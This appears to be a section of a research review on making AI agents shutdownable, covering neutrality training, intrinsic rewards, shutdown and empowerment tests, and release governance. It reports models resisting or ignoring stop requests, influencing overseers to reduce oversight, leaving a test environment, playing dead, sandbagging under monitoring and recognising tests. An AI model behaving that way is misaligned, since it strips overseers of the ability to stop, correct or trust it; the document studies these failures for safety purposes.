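### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

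A designer can try to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown, rather than give it a reason to obey. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A dust-collecting robot trained this way would reliably choose a ten-hour run in which it collects more dust over one in which it collects less. It would choose at random between a ten-hour run and a twenty-hour run, however much dust it could collect in either.

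This lack of preference differs from ordinary indifference, which the smallest improvement to one option can end. In Thornley's ice cream comparison, someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. For the robot, no improvement, however large, would make it prefer a longer run.

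A robot that resisted shutdown at random would be no use. Thornley's answer is that in the real world, an agent's actions only change the chances of running for different lengths of time. An agent that has no preference between two lengths has no reason to pay for a better chance of one of them. Thornley's example is an agent that makes paper clips:

| | Allows shutdown | Resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|
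| Chance of stopping after one step | 90% | 10% |
| Paper clips if it stops after one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paper clips if it stops after two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paper clips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares only runs of the same length, and because resisting would leave it with one fewer paper clip at either length, it allows the shutdown. Thornley proves that this follows from the agent's lack of preference between runs of different lengths, together with some further conditions that a competent agent should meet. The proof covers only cases where the agent loses something by resisting, so it would not cover the survival robot in the stop-button example, which lost nothing by disabling its button.

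Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced a reward to train this behaviour. The agent plays the same small world many times and can't remember its earlier choices. In each round it collects coins, and it can press a button that delays its shutdown. Its reward is:

reward = λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × coins collected / most coins possible in a run of that length

Here i is the round number, a is the number of earlier rounds that had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant below 1, such as 0.9. Suppose the agent chose the long run in both of the first two rounds. In the third, another long run would multiply its reward by 0.9, and a short one would multiply it by 1.11. Since the agent can't remember which length it has chosen too often, the best it can do is choose at random each time. Dividing by the most coins possible for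 that length makes a perfect short run earn as much as a perfect long one.

The *neutrality score* is the entropy of the agent's run lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent scores 1 bit if it chooses each half the time, 0.47 bits if it chooses the long run 90 percent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the long run. *Usefulness* is the share of coins the agent collects out of those it could have reached in a run of the length it chose.

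In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 new ones. They also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to choose between written descriptions of similar situations.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, neutrality reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, neutrality reward |
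|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

With two lengths, a neutrality score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of them about 79 percent of the time. The agents therefore still favoured one length in many grids, though far less than agents with the ordinary reward, which always chose the same length.

The more important question is whether neutral agents stop resisting shutdown. Cullen and colleagues gave the language model 100 situations in which influencing a human overseer would reduce oversight but raise the model's expected reward. The model influenced the overseer 91 percent of the time after ordinary training and 47 percent after neutrality training. Because 47 percent is close to half, the model may have learned to choose at random without learning to avoid the downside of resisting.

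A later summary of the work, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports better results. The average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama. After training, influencing shutdown was almost never the most likely choice. But in theory a neutral agent would never give anything up to influence its shutdown, and a probability of 0.23 is still far too high for a robot that people need to be able to stop.

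Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their jobs. Suppose a short run can earn 2 coins and a long one 100. A neutral agent that chooses each half the time collects 51 on average, yet still gets a perfect usefulness score. The number of coins it misses grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would be richer without paying, whether or not they went to jail. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

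Thornley answers a similar objection. The tax-dodger's reasoning fails because they would much rather be free than in jail, whereas a neutral agent has no such preference between a short run and a long one. This is a good defence against the charge that the agent is confused, but the owner may still care a great deal about the missing 49 coins. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in realistic settings, where they would act as if they couldn't change their chance of being shut down. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

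Acting this way could also make a robot careless. Someone certain that they couldn't change their chance of dying would have little reason to look before crossing the road. If the designer counts a fall down the stairs as just another way for a run to end, a neutral robot won't take a detour to avoid the stairs. The designer would have to penalise damage separately.

### Neutrality and rewards that favour a longer life

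Cullen and colleagues rewarded their agents for collecting coins, and their method may be less suited to an intrinsic reward. The calculations below apply their formula to the household robot and are not experimental results.

Curiosity fits this design fairly well. If the robot could earn at most 5 points for learning in a short run and 50 in a long one, dividing its score by the maximum for that run makes the best possible score 1 in both. The robot still has a reason to learn as much as it can in the time it has. The designer would need to estimate the maximums, but according to Cullen and colleagues, a rough estimate is enough.

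If reward is measured as a share of the points available, a robot rewarded for every step it keeps running gets 10 out of 10 in a short run and 100 out of 100 in a long one. Every run earns the same share, so the reward for self-preservation no longer guides the robot's behaviour.

**Homeostasis** needs a different scale if the robot only loses points. If the best possible run loses 10 points and a bad one loses 20, dividing each score by the best possible score gives 1 for the best run and 2 for the bad one, so the worse run scores higher.

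**Empowerment** is the hardest to combine with neutrality, because the chance of being stopped affects the score at every step. In the stop-button example, a robot with a one-step horizon had 1.8 bits of empowerment while the button worked and 2 bits once it was disabled. Over ten steps, leaving the button alone earns 18 bits and disabling it in the first step earns 19.8. Both runs have the same length, so a neutral robot can still prefer to disable the button. To prevent this, the designer would have to calculate empowerment as if nobody could stop the robot. A reward for people's power has a similar problem, because the owner's power depends on whether the robot will still be there to help.

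### What further learning does to each design

The proofs for Mentee and the safely interruptible agents described earlier cover an agent while it is still learning, but the proofs for the designs in this section do not cover an agent whose world model or policy keeps changing.

Neutrality is the most vulnerable to further training, because it exists only as a habit in the agent's weights. Agents trained with the ordinary reward had no neutrality, so further training with such a reward could gradually remove it. Continuing the neutrality training during use would be difficult, because the agent has to face the same situation repeatedly without remembering what it did. An agent that remembered could earn just as much reward by alternating between long and short runs, while having a definite preference each time. Thornley argues that an agent can keep its unusual preferences by making plans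 and sticking to them. This addresses the worry that the agent would choose to change its preferences, but not the worry that training would change them by accident.

A reward for people's power depends on the robot's model of the people around it. Learning can make that model better or worse, and both papers on human power warn of "wishful thinking", where a model is inaccurate in a convenient way. Such an error could change how many options the robot offers a person. With ζ at 2, the best number is about e^β − 1, where β is the robot's estimate of how consistently the person picks the option that suits them. If β is 2, the robot offers about six options. If the estimate drifts down to 1, the robot offers about two, and the person is better off by the robot's own measure.

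Drives written as formulas are easier to protect, because a person can read them and the designer can store them where learning doesn't alter them. But the robot keeps finding new ways to satisfy them, and the owner's wishes change. A robot that puts the apple in the right place for a month might then discover that rolling it off the edge of the table is quicker. Its drive would still fall to zero, so it would have no reason to check whether its owner wanted this. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues leave for future work the problem of alignment that adapts over long periods.

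## How such an agent could be tested before release

A developer can test a cleaning robot by weighing the dust it leaves behind, but a robot driven only by curiosity or empowerment has no task on which to measure its performance. A high intrinsic reward shows only that the robot is good at getting that reward, and it might get as much from breaking into the study as from exploring the kitchen. Testers therefore have to examine how the robot affects its own options and other people's, and how it responds to attempts to stop it.

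Testers also need something to compare the results with. In the stop-button example, even a robot acting at random disabled the button in about three runs out of four.

### Turning an ordinary run into a shutdown test

Testers can turn almost any recorded run into a shutdown test with ShutdownMod, the method Biyani and colleagues used to insert stop requests into records of software work. They cut the recording at a chosen point, add a stop request and see how the model being tested replies.

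Testers should cut each recording at several points, because compliance can change during a run. On one set of programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply with 1.6 percent of requests near the start and 6.1 percent near the end. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B's noncompliance rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent, largely because it called the request suspicious less often.

The wording of the shutdown request also matters. One request warned the agent that it had used 95 percent of its token budget and told it to terminate immediately. Kimi K3 treated the warning as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

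A test that counts only open refusals would miss most failures. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, 17 and 29 percent of non-compliant replies formally postponed or refused the shutdown. Most of the others simply gave the next command.

Biyani and colleagues suggest using the method on models that choose their own goals, which would bring it closer to agents without a task. For an agent that keeps learning, testers would also have to save its weights and notes at each point where they cut the recording, so that they don't give an earlier history to a later version of the agent.

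The method doesn't show that an agent that agrees to stop will stay stopped, because it blocks the agent's commands and records only its reply. It also can't detect an agent that prevents the request from being made. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. They propose putting the shutdown mechanism inside the agent's environment, where the agent could tamper with it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* did this on a very small scale in 2017, with a button that disabled interruptions.

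### Measuring the agent's control

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes a test that estimates effective empowerment, the control an agent actually exerts, from text records of what the agent did. The test needs no list of forbidden actions.

Suppose a record shows the household robot in the hall and, some steps later, in the garden. Two models are used to pick the actual later observation from a set that also contains wrong ones. The first is given only that the robot was in the hall, and the second is also given that it pressed the button for the garden door. If the garden has a probability of one quarter without the button press and nearly one with it, the action provides about 2 bits of information about the later observation. The average over many such moments is an estimate of how much information the robot's actions provide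 about what it observes later.

Song and colleagues tested the method on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When different sentences described the same position on the grid, the method's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for one that counted each sentence as a different state.

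The experiment most relevant to safety used the administration site of a simulated online shop. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored slightly below zero because of the approximation. The method therefore identified when the agent gained access, although nobody had specified that logging in was important.

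Logging in was part of the agent's job, so this was not power-seeking as defined here. The method can show a tester where an agent gained control, but a person still has to decide whether it was allowed to.

High estimates can also be misleading. In a customer-service test, small models invented tool calls. Each call produced a different error message, and the method counted this variety as control. On a set of web tasks, Qwen2.5-32B received a fairly high estimate despite doing badly on the tasks. In 40 percent of its runs, it had left the test server for real websites. Song and colleagues treat this as a flaw in a measure of ability, but for a safety tester, an agent leaving its test environment could be the most important finding.

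Low empowerment estimates are less informative than high ones. For example, a robot that had copied every key in the house but not yet used any would score no higher than before it copied them. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over what others believe and decide.

### Measuring what other people lose

Earlier tests for side effects focused on objects, such as a broken vase or a box stuck in a corner. Two later measures were more general. According to Yang and colleagues, *relative reachability* is based on which states the agent can still reach, and *attainable utility preservation* is based on whether it could still achieve various other objectives.

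Neither measures whether a person's own choices still make a difference. Suppose a robot pushes its owner's wheelchair into a different room every hour and ignores objections. Every room remains reachable, but the owner's empowerment over where to go is zero.

The measure that Yang and colleagues used for bystanders does capture this:

loss = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the tested assistant

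Suppose the owner can choose to reach any of eight rooms when the robot acts at random, but only four when it follows its trained policy. The loss is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The same calculation works for a robot with no user to serve, because it doesn't depend on the robot's objective.

Testers should also measure people's options with no robot present, because a robot that merely fails to help can look harmful compared with one that acts at random. These experiments are also limited because their simulated people don't adapt to the robot. Real people might stop using the kitchen because the robot is often in the way, and a test that assumes fixed habits would miss this.

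### Asking about motives

Testers can also ask language models what they would do. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 tests to score models on misaligned motives, dangerous capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. It multiplies the three scores, so a model with 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.12. The 13 models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

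Curiosity and power-seeking both count as misaligned motives in this framework, which tests each of them directly and indirectly:

| Motive | Direct test | Indirect test |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | How often the model asks for missing information when a request is ambiguous | How often it chooses to explore something unknown at a cost to safety |
| Power-seeking | How often it chooses power in multiple-choice questions with no obvious task | How readily its plans for a task include gathering resources or expanding its own powers |

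This distinction is useful because a model might deny wanting power and still plan to acquire it. However, all four are question-and-answer tests, so even the indirect ones measure what a model says it would do. The framework also averages the two results, which hides any difference between them. A model that scores 0.1 on the direct test and 0.7 on the indirect one gets the same 0.4 as one that scores 0.4 on both.

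The direct test of curiosity is poorly suited to robots. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues gave their robot a drive to seek clarification, which is a safety feature but would raise the robot's score for misaligned curiosity.

Huang and colleagues tested the models in 400 simulated cases to check whether the overall score predicts behaviour. A model failed if it carried out a specified harmful action without a monitor noticing. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the failure rate was 0.84. It fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models.

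This is good evidence that the simpler tests can predict the results of more elaborate ones. It is weaker evidence about what models would do unprompted, because some scenarios pushed them towards the harmful action. In one, the agent's instructions were to hide a copy of a dangerous program before deleting the original.

Multiplying the scores also makes the framework less suitable for curious robots. A robot that broke into every room in full view of its owner would score zero for evading monitoring, and so zero overall.

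### Can a test reveal why an agent preserves itself?

An agent that values survival for its own sake may behave just like one that needs to survive to do something else. In *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, Altman (2026) proposes telling the two apart by analysing records of their behaviour with a *quantum Boltzmann machine*. This is a statistical model that uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer.

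The model has eight hidden units, which respond to features of the record such as the agent's position, action and reward. Altman splits the units into two groups of four and calculates the entropy of one group, which Altman calls entanglement entropy. The hypothesis is that pursuing survival as an end in itself creates stronger links between the groups, which would raise this entropy.

In a grid of 100 squares, agents built to survive scored 0.381 higher on average than agents built to earn a task reward, and the full protocol separated the two types perfectly. But the size of the gap varied greatly between experiments:

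| Experiment | Gap |
|---|---|
| Main result, 30 runs per type | 0.381 |
| Later rerun with nominally the same settings | 0.577 |
| Comparison with other methods, 100 runs per type | 0.241 |
| Test of different model sizes, with eight hidden units | 0.038 |
| Grid of 2,500 squares | 0.0025 |
| A corridor instead of a grid, without retraining | −0.035 |

The protocol also wrongly flagged 40 percent of a control group with highly varied behaviour, and between 40 and 75 percent of agents designed to mimic a survival agent. An occupancy agent varies its actions by design, so it could easily trigger the same false alarm. If 5 agents in 100 pursued survival for its own sake, and the protocol caught all of them but wrongly flagged 40 percent of the rest, only 5 of its 43 alarms would be correct. Altman accepts that these failures rule out using the protocol on deployed systems.

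There is a more basic problem in the formula for the energy of the hidden units:

H(v) = −Σ aⱼ(v)hⱼ − Γ Σ σⱼˣ

Here v is the record of behaviour, aⱼ(v) is how strongly it pushes hidden unit j, and Γ is a constant. The symbols hⱼ and σⱼˣ both refer to unit j alone, and no term connects one hidden unit to another. For any given record, the units are therefore independent, and the entropy of a group is just the sum of its members' entropies:

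S(group) = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄

Two coins tossed separately have a total entropy of 2 bits even though they aren't linked. Similarly, a high score in this model shows that the individual units are uncertain, not that they are entangled. With Altman's settings, each unit can contribute at most about 0.58 in natural-log units, so four can contribute at most 2.33. The paper's average scores are all below this limit, as we would expect if the units are independent. Unless the program includes a connection that the formula leaves out, the experiments don't measure what the hypothesis is about.

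A unit is most uncertain when the record influences it least. The survival agents might therefore have scored higher simply because something about their movements or rewards weakened that influence. Altman reports finding no similar gap with ordinary statistical models, but the paper compares average activity rather than entropy for those models, so the comparison doesn't show that the quantum formula was needed.

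The protocol uses only the record of an agent's behaviour, so two agents with identical records must get identical scores, even if their motives differ. No improvement to the formula could therefore fully solve the original problem.

A more promising approach is to change the situation until the motives lead to different behaviour. Testers could let a curious robot learn everything in a house, after which it should stop resisting shutdown if it had resisted only to keep exploring. If it still avoided the off switch, that would suggest it had come to value survival for its own sake, although the avoidance could also be an old habit. Testers could then subtract a little reward each time the robot avoided the switch, which would help to distinguish the two because a habit should fade.

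### What a passed test shows

If testers press the robot's switch 300 times and it works every time, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, provided the trials are independent. But at a failure rate of 1 percent, an owner who used the switch once a week would have about a 41 percent chance of at least one failure in a year. The result also applies only to the version of the robot that the testers used, in similar conditions.

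Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask when good behaviour carries over to a slightly different setting. They call an agent safe if it reliably ends up in one of the absorbing states chosen by the designer, such as being switched off.

Suppose that in the test house, every policy with an expected reward within ε of the best possible reaches the off state in at most N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar house, every policy within ε/2 of the best possible reaches it in at most N + 1 steps, subject to one further condition. They measure similarity by comparing rewards and what happens next:

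distance between two states = max over actions of [c × difference in reward + (1 − c) × distance between the states that follow]

For example, let c be 0.1, and suppose staying on the charger earns 1 point per step in one house and 0.9 in the other. The distance d then satisfies d = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × d, so d = 0.1.

The further condition is that no other state closely resembles being off. Suppose the new house has a socket that puts the robot into a sleep mode from which it can wake itself, with a small chance of success at each step. For a long time, a sleeping robot looks like one that is off. Gunter and colleagues show that adding such a state can make every near-optimal policy avoid real shutdown, however small the difference between the two settings. They call this "playing dead". Testers should therefore check that a motionless robot is really off.

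The theorem guarantees only that an agent that is already safe will stay safe. A robot rewarded for survival fails the first requirement, because its best policy is to stay on. The curious robot whose reward halved with each lesson is a borderline case. It scored 1.68 if it left the stop button alone and 1.64 if it disabled the button first. If ε is 0.05, both policies count as near-optimal, and one of them never reaches the off state. The guarantee would then not apply to this robot, even though its best policy is safe.

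Gunter and colleagues also mention several practical limits. The permitted difference between settings may be extremely small. In the worst case, the time to calculate the distance grows faster than the fifth power of the number of states, so the calculation takes more than 32 times as long when the number of states doubles. A robot can also meet the definition even if it resists shutdown for a while, or only because it has a small chance of breaking down at every step.

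Continual learning makes the conditions harder to meet. A second result by Gunter and colleagues applies to systems such as language models. It limits how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs move away from those in the test, but it assumes a fixed policy. They suggest treating the agent's memory as part of the state, so that the learning rule becomes the fixed policy. This works mathematically, but a robot with a year of new experience is in a very different state from when it was tested, even if the house hasn't changed.

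The result about near-optimal policies is more flexible because it can cover a robot that improves during use. But it applies only while the robot stays near-optimal for a known reward, and a learning robot may not. The state would also have to include everything the robot has learned, because that determines its curiosity reward. Neither result therefore lets a developer test a continual learner once and rely on the answer.

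### When the agent may know it is being tested

A test is also less informative if the agent recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Biyani and colleagues see this as a particular concern for shutdown tests, and cite *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025). In tests by Huang and colleagues, models scored 0.71 out of 1 on average at recognising which stage of development or use they were in and whether a file in their environment was monitoring them. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere if the model can recognise the test, even though it may not act on that recognition.

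Realistic material can make tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was at least 0.95 for tests built from benchmark tasks and 0.79 for tests built from recordings of real developers at work, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. This is encouraging, but the estimates don't show whether the tested agents themselves suspected a test.

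Testers can also measure how an agent's behavior changes when it is told that it is being tested. Huang and colleagues gave models the same questions under two prompts, one describing a monitored evaluation and the other unmonitored use. A difference in accuracy suggested that a model was deliberately underperforming. The same comparison would work for shutdown requests, though it would be less useful if the model disregarded both prompts.

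A household robot could learn to behave differently during tests without knowing what a test is. If people in white coats press its switch every day in the laboratory, it may learn to keep the switch accessible when it sees a white coat. Testers should therefore vary the people, rooms and times as much as they can.

### A protocol for agents without a task

The protocol below draws on the methods in this section and the problems described earlier. No published study appears to have carried out all of it.

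| What testers do | What would count against release |
|---|---|
| Let several copies run for a long time without a task, among locked rooms, other people's property and a working off switch | A copy enters or takes something that is off limits |
| Run matched copies without the intrinsic reward | The rewarded copies gain control or block the switch clearly more often |
| Ask the agent to stop, and press the switch, at varied moments and when stopping would cost it little or a lot of reward | The switch fails more often than a limit set in advance, or resistance rises with the reward at stake |
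| Measure people's options with the agent, with a random agent and with no agent | Someone loses options they have not agreed to give up |
| Repeat these tests after set amounts of learning | Results get steadily worse, even if they are still within the limits |
| Restrict the agent's permissions from outside, and regularly save versions to return to | The agent can change its own permissions, or returning to an earlier version doesn't bring back the earlier behaviour |

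The matched copies need similar skills. A robot that has never had a reward may leave a door locked only because it doesn't know how to unlock doors. Testers could train all the copies the same way, then remove the intrinsic reward from half and let both groups continue learning.

Tests also need enough runs. In the stop-button example, around 50 runs of each robot would usually be enough to tell the occupancy robot from one acting at random, but five would not.

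Stop tests can change an agent that learns. If people press a robot's stop switch hundreds of times, the robot may learn to avoid the switch, as Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot learned to avoid the yard. Testers should run these tests on copies of the agent and discard the copies afterward, so that the released agent doesn't learn from the tests.

How soon an agent should be retested depends on how much it has learned since the last test, rather than on how much time has passed. The robot that began to pick the lock on the study door did so because everywhere else had become familiar, which might take a week in a small flat and a year in a large house. Developers could run some copies in simulation, where they would learn faster than the robots in people's homes. If a copy started picking locks, the developers would have some warning that the robots in homes might do the same. But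 robots with different experiences can develop differently, so developers would still need to test the robots already in use.

A saved version must include everything that learning can change. For a curious robot, this means its policy, its notes and the networks that calculate its reward. Even fully restoring an earlier version may fix the problem only temporarily, because the same robot in the same house could learn the same behaviour again. The developer would also have to change the reward or the permissions that led to the behaviour.

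### Who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable

No set of tests can rule out every failure, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier and colleagues compare this to building a playground. Children will sometimes fall, but designers can limit the height and soften the ground. They argue that the risk left after all precautions is acceptable only under three conditions:

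- It is limited, taking into account how likely and severe the harm is, who is exposed and whether the damage can be repaired.
- The developer can justify it publicly, including to the people who bear it. A small risk may still be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users.
- People can revise the judgement as circumstances change.

Developers test the robot and document what it can do and what they still don't know about it. A group that includes specialists in the intended setting, regulators, social scientists and ethicists then lists what could go wrong there. The group can accept the risk, reject the robot for that setting, or say what would have to change first. For example, if the protocol showed that a robot blocked its switch more often as it learned, the group could send it back to the developers.

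A robot that passes is first used in an organisation such as a museum or a hospital, where several people can supervise it and gradually extend where it is allowed to go. Their findings set the limits on what the robot may later learn in a private home.

This arrangement suits continual learners better than a single approval does, because release becomes a series of decisions that people can reverse. Its weakness is that the group relies on the developer's own documents. A developer might not have looked for power-seeking, or might have reason to play down what it found, so independent testers would need access to the robot and its saved versions. Van Lier and colleagues do not specify who would oversee each stage, what laws would enforce it, or how the framework, which they wrote for robots, would need to change for systems based on language models. A developer can release a software agent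 to millions of people in a day, which leaves much less time to notice a problem and reverse the decision than when robots enter homes one at a time.
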